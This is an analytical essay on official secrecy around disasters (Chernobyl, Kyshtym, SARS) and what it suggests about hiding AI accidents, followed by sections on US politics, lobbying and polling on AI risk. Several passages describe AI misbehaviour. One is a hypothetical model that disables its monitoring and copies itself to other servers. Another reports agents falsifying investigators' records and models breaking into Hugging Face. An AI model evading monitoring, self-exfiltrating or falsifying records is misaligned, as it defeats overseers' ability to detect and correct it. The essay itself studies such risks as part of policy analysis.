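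Greater openness would not have saved most of the roughly 30 workers and firefighters who died at Chernobyl from the explosion or acute radiation sickness, but it could have helped children who drank contaminated milk. The milk contained iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a milk ban helps most in the first few weeks. ARPANSA (2024), Australia's radiation safety agency, reports that tens of thousands of children received thyroid doses above 1 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation. The highest dose measured after the Windscale fire was 0.16 gray. Secrecy explains only part of this difference, because Chernobyl released roughly a thousand times as much iodine-131 as Windscale. *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* (Baverstock and Williams, 2006) reports that by 2006 the accident had caused several thousand thyroid cancers but very few deaths from them.

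Governments agreed two treaties in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. One obliges a country to tell others promptly about an accident whose radiation might significantly affect them, and the other organises emergency help. The Option Space, a newsletter that has compared such crises with AI, attributes the speed to conditions already in place. The IAEA had experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. The cause was clear, and the fallout had crossed borders. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 produced no treaty, since its effects stayed within one country. The 2011 Fukushima accident, which has the same rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear accidents, led only to a non-binding plan.

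An explosion like the one at Kyshtym would probably not trigger the duty to notify today, because Kyshtym's fallout stayed inside the Soviet Union.

### SARS, 2002 and 2003

SARS was a natural disease, not a technological accident, but it shows how censorship can delay a warning in a country with mobile phones and international flights. The first known patient fell ill in Foshan, in southern China, on 16 November 2002. Under Chinese rules at the time, an outbreak was a state secret until the health ministry announced it. According to a 2004 history of the epidemic by the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, experts sent the provincial health bureau a report marked top secret in late January 2003, and for three days nobody with the authority to open it was available.

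Text messages about a deadly flu spread in early February. On 11 February officials acknowledged 305 cases and five deaths and said the outbreak was under control. Ten days later an infected doctor checked into a hotel in Hong Kong. Other guests caught the disease and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada, where the Chinese authorities had no power over hospitals or newspapers. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March.

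Officials went on hiding the scale of the outbreak in Beijing. The health minister said on 3 April that there had been 12 cases in the city. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that one military hospital alone had admitted 60 patients, seven of whom had died. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's count from 37 to 339, and the minister and the city's mayor lost their posts.

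The WHO's final count for SARS was 8,096 cases and 774 deaths, 349 of them in mainland China. Nobody knows how many an earlier warning would have prevented. About a fifth of the patients were health workers, who had the most to gain from knowing what they were treating. Governments later changed the International Health Regulations so that the WHO could follow up reports from unofficial sources without waiting for the affected country to report an outbreak first.

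### When concealment works

| Accident | What officials hid | What exposed it | Delay before outsiders reported it | Delay before the government admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale | The full findings of the inquiry | The release of old papers | 30 years | 30 years |
| Kyshtym | The explosion | An exile, scientific papers and CIA files | 19 years | Almost 32 years |
| Sverdlovsk | The source of the anthrax | The émigré press, then a map of the victims | Less than a year, but 15 years for proof | 13 years |
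| Chernobyl | The explosion, then the design fault | Swedish radiation monitors | 2 days | 2 days for the explosion; years for the design fault |
| SARS | The outbreak, then its scale | Text messages, cases abroad and a surgeon | About 3 months | 5 months |

Concealment lasts when one state controls the site, the instruments that could detect the harm, and the press. The Soviet government controlled all three at Kyshtym. At Chernobyl it controlled the site and the press, but not the radiation monitors in Sweden. China lost this control once SARS patients reached foreign hospitals.

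Windscale fits this pattern less neatly, because Britain had a free press and an opposition that asked good questions. But Macmillan was hiding a document, which outsiders couldn't detect the way they could detect fallout drifting over a border, so it stayed secret as long as the few people with copies kept quiet. Hiding the danger itself, as at Sverdlovsk, can kill people within days, while hiding the causes does slower damage because other people go on making the same mistakes.

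Detecting an accident may not be enough to expose it either. The CIA detected Kyshtym and said nothing in public, and good scientists found the meat story plausible until they could visit Sverdlovsk. The table also includes only accidents that eventually became public, so governments are probably somewhat better at hiding them than it suggests.

### How secrecy stops organisations learning

Secrecy inside an organisation can be as harmful as secrecy towards the public. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified records and interviews about American nuclear weapons. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm rang, which was the signal for pilots to take off in fighters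 armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

Nobody was hurt, so the incident should have been an opportunity to learn without injuries. Sagan argues that organisations often fail to learn from near-accidents for four reasons. The causes are usually ambiguous, and officials can treat a near-accident as proof that the safeguards worked. Leaders prefer explanations that blame somebody junior. People who expect punishment leave things out of their reports. Secrecy keeps the details from other units with the same weakness and from outsiders who might challenge the official version.

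The Soviet nuclear industry had a clear warning before Chernobyl. In 1975 a reactor of the same type near Leningrad suffered fuel damage in an accident that revealed some of the same design problems. The authorities kept the accident secret, and operators at other plants did not get a proper account of it.

Researchers in the "high reliability" school are more optimistic than Sagan. They point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where staff handle dangerous technology with few accidents. But the aviation industry had to learn to share reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

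The US government responded by setting up a scheme in which pilots report near misses to the space agency NASA. The reports are confidential, but NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons to the people who need them. California's AI incident reports can't reach other developers, so the state could repeat United's mistake of not warning other airlines.

### What carries over to AI

An AI accident that reaches another organization's computers resembles Chernobyl in that outsiders can detect it. Hugging Face, for example, stopped the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI had noticed it. A government would struggle to hide such an accident for long, especially if the victim was in another country.

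Misbehaviour inside one company's computers is closer to Kyshtym. Suppose a model switched off its monitoring during a test, copied itself to another of the developer's servers and ran there for a week. No other company would notice. The developer would own the site and all the monitoring equipment, and might disclose very little in a report to a state office.

Evidence of an AI accident would also be easier to lose, because a company can delete its logs in an afternoon or not keep them at all. At Kyshtym, the main long-lived contaminant was strontium-90, which takes almost 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. That is why Medvedev could find signs of it in papers about fish. AI also adds a problem that none of the five cases had, because a model may be able to falsify the records that investigators rely on, as some agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

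But an American developer doesn't control the press, and its staff can leave and talk, as several did in 2026. Other developers train similar models and may run into the same problem independently. Once a company has released a model, anyone can try to reproduce its bad behaviour, whereas nobody could rerun the explosion at Mayak. I think a serious accident at a large commercial developer in a democracy is unlikely to stay hidden for decades. Hiding one for some months is much more plausible, and hiding its detailed causes is more plausible still, as happened at Windscale. The Soviet cases are a better guide to accidents on military networks, where the state could control the site and the instruments and forbid the staff to speak.

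Kyshtym also suggests that rivals won't always expose each other's accidents. An intelligence agency that learned of an accident at a foreign AI developer might keep quiet to protect its source, or to avoid awkward questions about developers at home.

### Censorship of AI failures in China

China's government is the most able to keep an AI failure out of the news, because it can tell newspapers what to print and make social media companies delete posts. Outsiders can't easily tell how often it does this, since successful censorship leaves them little to count. The clearest examples of censorship involve related subjects rather than AI failures themselves.

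In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people, after automatic signalling equipment failed. Chinese media received instructions, later leaked, to use official information and not to investigate the cause. But passengers and bystanders had already posted about the crash online, and people were so angry that the government published an investigation in December that blamed design flaws and poor management. In 2022 a seller on a foreign hacking forum offered what seemed to be Shanghai police records on about a billion people. The Chinese social network Weibo blocked hashtags about the leak, but foreign journalists reported it.

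Failures of automated systems do sometimes become public. In March 2025 a Xiaomi electric car crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three students. Its driver-assistance system had been steering until seconds before the impact. The crash was national news within days, and Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. Regulators then told carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems could do. A fatal crash leaves bereaved families and wreckage, so it is much harder to hide than a failed test in a data centre.

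Chinese officials may know much more than the Chinese public does. Rules that took effect in November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within an hour, and companies must report newly found software flaws to them within two days. The authorities then decide what to publish.

Censors have less power over the models themselves. Many of China's best models are open, so foreign researchers can test them and publish what they find. But if an accident happened during training, or with a model the developer never released, those researchers would have nothing to test.

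## Why would officials who see a danger not say so in public?

Officials who believe that AI is dangerous may have several reasons to keep quiet, and the evidence for some is much better than for others. American leaders openly cite the race with China. A former cybersecurity official has said on the record that executives stop policies by calling the president, and that staff are afraid to take a position before he does. Officials may also want to use the models themselves, worry that a warning would commit them to act, or expect the public to panic, but these motives are mostly inferred from how officials behave.

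Most of this evidence is about why officials don't regulate AI, which is a slightly different question from why they don't talk about its dangers. A minister could warn the public about AI while opposing every new rule on it.

### The race with China

People who make the race argument say the first country to build much more capable AI will gain a huge military and economic advantage, and that China will keep building it whether or not the United States does. They argue that American restraint would therefore leave the danger in place and give a rival control of it. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," Trump said on 29 September, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had privately warned him that "even a month" could put the lead at risk, according to Tech Times' *Zuckerberg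 Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026).

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made the same case after scientists called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had soon afterwards announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the institute's warning that a ban by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Some Democrats worry about China too. Mint reported that in August 2026 five Democratic senators who wanted permanent safety testing also warned that opaque restrictions on American models could make Chinese ones look cheaper and easier to get.

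Roussel and colleagues treat the argument as a game in which two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries an assumed 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. The table shows the average results for the United States in a simpler version with two equally capable countries. China's results are the mirror image. Winning safely is worth 200 points and losing is worth nothing. A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.

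| What the two countries do | US result if a catastrophe costs 200 points | US result if a catastrophe costs 800 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 100 | 100 |
| The US races and China pauses | 140 | 50 |
| The US pauses and China races | −30 | −120 |
| Both race | 55 | −35 |

If a catastrophe means losing 200 points, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. China reasons the same way, so they both race and get 55 points each, when they could have had 100 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly what people have in mind when they say a pause is naive.

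If a catastrophe means a loss of 800 points, the best choice depends on what the rival does. The United States should pause if China pauses and race if China races, so it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that this situation, called a trust dilemma, is the better description of a race to superintelligence.

For mutual restraint to be stable, leaders must first believe that a catastrophe would be bad enough. In this game it has to mean a loss of about 470 points, or 2.3 times what a safe win is worth. A president who sees no risk of catastrophe will want to race even if the risk is real. The threshold is lower if losing the race is less terrible. It falls to about 270 points if the loser still gets 60, perhaps because it can buy the winner's technology. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when the countries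 are nearly level. When one is well ahead, it may want to pause while the other sees a chance to overtake.

Each country must also be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond. Gan (2026) models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* and finds that a pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the deal. The deal gets harder to keep over time because both countries go on installing chips, so the later a secret restart began, the faster it would go. In Gan's main example, the agreement can last nearly 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. *The Manhattan Trap*, by contrast, argues that imperfect checks could be enough because racing is so much worse for both sides than restraint.

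Gan's model also bears on Zuckerberg's warning about a single month, because in the model a leader that paused for a month would keep its lead. A rival six months behind would need a year to catch up even if the leader stopped completely, because the rival makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements of China's progress.

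Rivalry is a documented motive for refusing to slow down, but a less convincing one for staying silent. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy told the United Nations that everyone on Earth lived under a nuclear sword of Damocles, while he was expanding America's missile forces. Silence can even be harmful in a trust dilemma, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Each side then needs evidence that the other fears a catastrophe, and a leader's public warning is a fairly easy way to provide some.

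Rivalry also gives officials a more practical reason to stay silent. Before a G20 meeting in September, a White House official said the United States would press other countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). Making that request while calling American models dangerous would be awkward. Still, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was open to discussions with China about avoiding shared dangers, TVN24's *Bez zmian. Ta trójka miała przekonać Trumpa* reported.

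### How much money is at stake

Some economists at first credited AI spending with half or more of American economic growth in 2025, and one estimate reached 92 percent. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that Trump and his advisers took such figures as proof that regulation must not get in the way. Economists at several large banks later put the direct contribution as low as zero, because American companies buy so much of the equipment abroad.

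Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate the effect. By the third quarter of 2026, building data centers had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Together with the stock market boom that came with it, the building had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. In the model, if the building stopped and the stock gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which would hurt but be far milder than a recession.

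The model may understate the danger of a sudden loss of confidence. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies will exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, be more than their operations bring in. These companies increasingly rely on leases, private credit and other outside money. An official who called their main product dangerous might scare off lenders as well as shareholders.

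A politician could reasonably worry that a public warning would hurt share prices, especially if they still believed the early growth figures. But no official is on record as having held back a warning for that reason, so this economic motive for silence is an inference. There is much better evidence of an economic motive for avoiding regulation.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from work on AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) calculated that six technology companies employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported record spending for the third quarter, totaling $5.79 million in their filings. A watchdog group put the total higher, at $7.5 million, and the companies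 use different accounting methods, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

The companies spent far more on elections, but not all on the same side. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival Public First Action, which wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

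Leading the Future's most famous target was Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. The group spent $8 million against him, and he lost his primary in June. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, told WIRED that such spending was meant to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety" (quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*).

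Fear of campaign advertisements is the most direct way anyone has proposed for money to keep officials silent, but the evidence for it is mixed. Public First spent $15 million on Bores's behalf. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million in the midterms as a whole, compared with about $54 million for Leading the Future. Congress was also the most vocal part of the federal government on AI, even though its members were the ones who had to fear the advertisements.

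### Calls to the president

Phone calls to Trump seem to have achieved more than most of this spending. In May 2026 he called off a White House ceremony for an executive order that would have let the government examine frontier models up to 90 days before release. Some executives were already travelling to Washington for it. Trump said he was worried the order could be "a blocker". According to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, the Washington Post reported that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had all contacted him in the hours before he cancelled.

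Musk said this was false and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* The evidence about Sacks is stronger. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* summarises a Politico report citing a senior White House official, who said Sacks had first signalled that he could accept the draft, then called Trump that morning without telling even his own staff. The order that Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days instead of 90.

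Something similar happened in September, after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry-funded oversight body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. Musk, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang each spoke to Trump against it, and the administration dropped the idea, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump*. Their main complaint was that the body would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, an argument about competition that doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. Later that month Trump announced the companies' voluntary commitment. Zuckerberg had pitched it to him at a state dinner for Xi and then drafted it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

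Michael Garcia was associate chief of policy at CISA, the federal agency that defends civilian computer systems, until June. He told Sanger and Volz that executives call the president when they hear of a possible new policy, and "that then leads to a policy changing or being killed". Garcia named no cases, but he spoke on the record, and his account fits what happened in May and September.

Industry pressure does not fully explain the government's silence. OpenAI's chief lobbyist broadly supported the May order, and by September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for more oversight. Trump heard from both sides and mostly agreed with those who wanted less oversight.

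### Getting ahead of the president

Garcia also said that "there is a fear of getting ahead of the president". Other former officials told Sanger and Volz that some people in the White House and elsewhere in the administration wanted to do more about AI's risks but didn't want to cross Trump. This is the best available evidence that what American officials say differs from what they believe. It comes from people who had left, so they could speak more freely, but some of them may hold grudges.

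According to reports from inside the White House, several of the most senior people in the government thought models like Anthropic's Mythos were dangerous in some way, but their views mostly reached the public through anonymous briefings. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, was receptive. Both favored a framework in which companies would voluntarily show the government new models first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter limits on models like Mythos because he feared that China would get them, TechCentral.ie reported.

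Staff had good reason to be careful. In September Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). After the May order collapsed, one official said it was something "doomers", a mocking word for people who fear catastrophe, had wanted. A civil servant who wrote an alarming report for the public would be risking their career, and the White House might not publish the report.

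Fear of the president can explain why the people who work for him stay silent, but not why he does. Under a worried president, the same fear would give officials a reason to sound worried too.

### Wanting the same capabilities

Armies and spy agencies want the abilities that make frontier models alarming. A model that finds flaws in software can help an agency repair its own systems or break into someone else's. At a cybersecurity conference in Washington in September, Sanger and Volz found that nearly every panel discussed the promise of AI, including for military operations and espionage, and hardly anyone talked about slowing it down. Trump's June memorandum on wider access for national security staff is further evidence of this interest.

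The government's treatment of Anthropic shows how strong this wish can be. In April, while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court over its blacklisting, Bessent and Wiles met its chief executive. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reports that both sides wanted to keep that dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government.

Agencies have kept quiet about a danger before because it was useful to them. The NSA found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for more than five years, according to a 2017 Washington Post report. It told Microsoft only after someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organizations had not installed it by May, when criminals used the stolen tool to spread the WannaCry virus and disrupted hospitals across England.

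Nobody has shown that an agency has kept quiet about a frontier model in the same way. The government's own use of these models may explain how officials word their warnings better than why they stay silent. American officials are fairly willing to say that a model would be dangerous in an enemy's hands, as they did in the June letter to Anthropic. That warning leaves them free to use the model themselves, whereas a warning that it might escape anyone's control would also apply to the Pentagon.

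### What a warning would commit them to

An official who names a danger will soon face questions about what the government is doing about it. In August 2012, President Barack Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later, a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Critics spent years attacking Obama for not bombing in response, though he did get a deal to remove Syria's declared stockpile. He would have had much less to explain if he had never mentioned a red line, and his military options would have been the same.

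AI would put a president in a similar position. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September that the risk of mass extinction over the next decade was above 10 percent. A president who publicly put the risk at even a tenth of that could hardly say that companies should police themselves. People would blame him for the lost growth if nothing bad happened, and they could use his statement to show that he had known of the danger if something did.

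Officials may fear that a public warning would lead to binding measures, though none has said so publicly. The argument over the May order gives some indirect support for this. The draft said plainly that it created no duty to get a licence. Sacks and the executives replied that companies would feel compelled to seek clearance anyway, and that a later administration could use the system more harshly.

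The British case gives some support to the worry that warning of a danger creates pressure to act on it. When Burnham gave his warning in November, he announced new measures alongside it, and he could not easily have described the danger and offered nothing. MPs had also just listed the powers he lacked, so anyone who wants to hold him to his words can cite that list.

### Does the public panic?

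There is very little sign in the American record on AI that officials keep quiet to prevent panic, although people often assume this of governments. Sacks did say that Jacob Coxon's warnings were "designed to scare the public", but he added that the aim was to bring about onerous regulation, which suggests that he was more worried about regulation than about panic.

Fear of causing panic would also be a poor reason for silence. Sociologists have studied behavior in fires, floods and bombings for decades and found that people seldom panic, meaning that they seldom flee blindly with no thought for others. When the World Trade Center was attacked in 2001, about 99 percent of the people below the floors the planes hit got out, and survivors described orderly queues on the stairs and strangers helping each other. *Elites and Panic* (2008), by Lee Clarke and Caron Chess, argues that researchers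 should look more closely at the people in charge. Officials may withhold information because they expect the public to panic, they may cause a panic themselves, or they may panic while everyone else stays calm.

Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is an example of the harm. Two days after the storm reached New Orleans, while people were still trapped in flooded houses, the mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop search and rescue and deal with looters. Kathleen Tierney, Christine Bevc and Erica Kuligowski found in *Metaphors Matter* (2006) that news reports had greatly exaggerated the lawlessness, and that the exaggeration helped justify treating survivors as a threat.

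This research applies only partly to AI because it mostly concerns dangers that people can see and run away from. Financial panics do happen, partly because it can be sensible to withdraw your money if you expect everyone else to. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, and the bank failed. If Bessent believed that Mythos could break into banks, he had a better reason than most to choose his words carefully. That would justify warning the banks before the public, but not staying silent about the danger after the banks had repaired their systems.

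### What officials say themselves

Officials themselves say they are striking a balance. The White House told Sanger and Volz that it continued to balance innovation and security, but gave no specifics. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at the September conference that the administration was trying to balance "running at speed" with securing its systems and keeping the technology from adversaries.

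This is partly true. The brief removal of Anthropic's models in June is roughly what a government that cared about both goals would do. Some officials may also have sincerely weighed the danger and judged it smaller than the companies' critics do.

But officials can balance two things and still speak openly about both. The US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines that can kill people when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, and it makes manufacturers print the most serious risks in a black box at the top of the prescribing information. Cairncross was speaking to security professionals less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but he did not directly address the break-in.

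## What does the public know, and does its concern move governments?

Most Americans are worried about AI and want the federal government to regulate it more, so Washington's calm does not reflect public opinion. But when pollsters ask voters which issue matters most, hardly anyone names AI. Public anger did move some American governments in 2026, mainly state and local ones, but most of that anger was about data centers, the large buildings of computers that train and run AI models.

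### How worried Americans are

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organization, has asked since 2021 whether the "increased use" of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned, up from 37 percent in 2021, and only 9 percent were more excited.

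Blunter questions got similar answers. In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults in mid-March, 55 percent said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year earlier (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, 57 percent said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Yet the same people split almost evenly on whether AI was good or bad for them personally.

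The October poll also asked how great a risk various harms were as AI grows. The shares who answered "high risk" were:

- 73 percent for AI hacking secure computer systems
- 65 percent for the loss of many jobs
- 62 percent for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI
- 54 percent for greater economic inequality
- 33 percent for human extinction

The finding that a third of the country sees a high risk of extinction is startling but hard to interpret. "High" could mean 5 percent to one person and 60 percent to another, and people lose nothing by agreeing with a pollster. An online survey of 51,993 Americans, commissioned by Anthropic in November and December 2025, suggests that extinction is not people's main worry. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64 percent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

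People seem to know AI mostly through the products they use. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans from an online panel short stories in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Participants readily recognized failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts. They often missed failures that began with the developer's choices, such as how it collected data or when it released the product. The public has even less chance of noticing when a model misbehaves inside a developer's laboratory.

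### Do they trust the government to deal with it?

Public concern mostly does not move governments. In a poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May, two-thirds said US government policy certainly or probably would not make sure people used AI appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). In the October poll by ABC and its partners, two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, as did 54 percent of Republicans.

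The public also ranks the goals differently from the White House. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important to the government. Fewer than half said the same of competing with China. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, found that most wanted AI development to slow down and most also thought the country must develop it faster than China, so a politician could cite the survey to support either position.

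Neither party has much to gain from public concern about AI yet. ABC's poll found that 26 percent trusted Democrats more on AI and 19 percent trusted Republicans more, while 49 percent trusted neither. Someone who wants stricter rules but trusts neither party to write them has no obvious way to vote for such rules.

### Concern is not the same as priority

Four polls from the weeks around the November elections show how much AI's apparent importance to voters depends on the question asked. They appear in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* and Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

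| Poll | Respondents | What the pollster asked | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll, November | People who had voted | How big a factor AI and data centers were in their vote for Congress | 23 percent "crucial", 33 percent "major" |
| Pew, 28 September to 4 October | Registered voters | How important AI was to their vote | 44 percent "very important"; 11th of 16 issues |
| Gallup, 1 to 19 October | 1,057 registered voters | How important each of 11 issues was to their vote | 10th, ahead of climate change |
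| New York Times and Siena, October | Voters | Which issue was most important in deciding their vote for Congress | Under 1 percent chose AI and data centers |

NBC and Pew let people call any number of issues important, and 84 percent of Pew's respondents called the economy very important. The New York Times and Siena asked for a single issue. All four results can be true of the same electorate, but the Times/Siena result is the best guide to whether a member of Congress will lose their seat over AI. NBC's question also covered data centers, so its 56 percent includes people whose main complaint was their electricity bill.

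Congressional staff already expected AI to decide few votes. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6 percent included AI or data centers, while 93 percent included inflation and the cost of living. Staffers who believed this had little reason to advise their bosses to focus on frontier models that autumn.

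The president's party also faced less pressure than the average suggests. AI was very important to 54 percent of people supporting Democratic candidates for Congress but to only 34 percent of those supporting Republicans.

### What insiders expect and the public does not

People who build AI expect much faster progress than the public does. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Anthropic, which also surveyed its own staff and got 1,334 responses. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91 percent of the responding staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75 percent of their own work by then, while American workers estimated 28 percent for theirs.

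Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. About a quarter of each group thought current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38 percent of the public. Depending on the task, 19 to 40 percent of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, while no more than 2 percent of staff thought so for any task.

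TecnoAndroid argues that privileged access to new models can't fully explain the gap, because it should have made staff rate today's AI more highly too. That is fair, but access could still affect expectations. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes that Anthropic's staff often get to try unreleased models, and someone who has watched each model outperform the last may expect the next to do the same. Using AI also seems to matter. Among Americans who regularly use it at work, 56 percent thought that by 2030 it would manage at least seven of eight listed tasks, which ranged from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery. The figure was 28 percent among those who had never used it and 96 percent among Anthropic's staff.

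The surveys are good evidence of a gap in expectations, but they can't show which group is right. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join Anthropic, and the company's value depends on others believing in rapid progress too. The staff also all work for one developer, and those who answered may differ from those who didn't. The 91 percent figure is about a Nobel-level discovery, so it doesn't measure fear of a catastrophe.

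AI experts were far more optimistic about AI than ordinary Americans in surveys that Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. Much of the public dislikes where AI is going but doesn't expect it to advance very far, so they worry a lot about jobs and chatbots but feel less urgency about systems that don't yet exist.

Expectations can shift, though. Morning Consult repeated the Nobel question with 7,613 adults in September, when warnings from Anthropic's staff and chief executive were in the news, and the share rose from 39 to 44 percent.

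### Why concern may not produce action

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, offers the best-known evidence that voters give politicians little reason to prepare for disasters. Healy and Malhotra combined county records of American disaster damage and federal disaster spending with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief spending, which pays for help after a disaster, from preparedness spending, which pays for measures such as strengthening buildings beforehand. They then tested whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more of each.

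Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage, yet the government spent roughly 15 times as much on relief. Their statistical estimate may be too high. A 2005 study for the federal emergency agency, FEMA, found that FEMA's grants saved about $4 per dollar. Even at that rate, preparedness was a very good investment.

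Preparing for an AI disaster would be even harder to justify to voters. Americans have seen many floods, so they can imagine what a levee prevents. A president who stopped a dangerous model from escaping could show voters only that nothing had happened, and the model's developer might say that nothing would have happened anyway. Voters would have no way to check, so they might reasonably doubt the president.

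The comparison has limits. Healy and Malhotra studied money that went to particular counties, whereas a testing rule gives no one money. Also, in a Gallup poll that Gold (2025) cites in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 80 percent of adults said they wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But people probably favoured flood defences too, and the study is about what voters reward in elections, not what they say they support.

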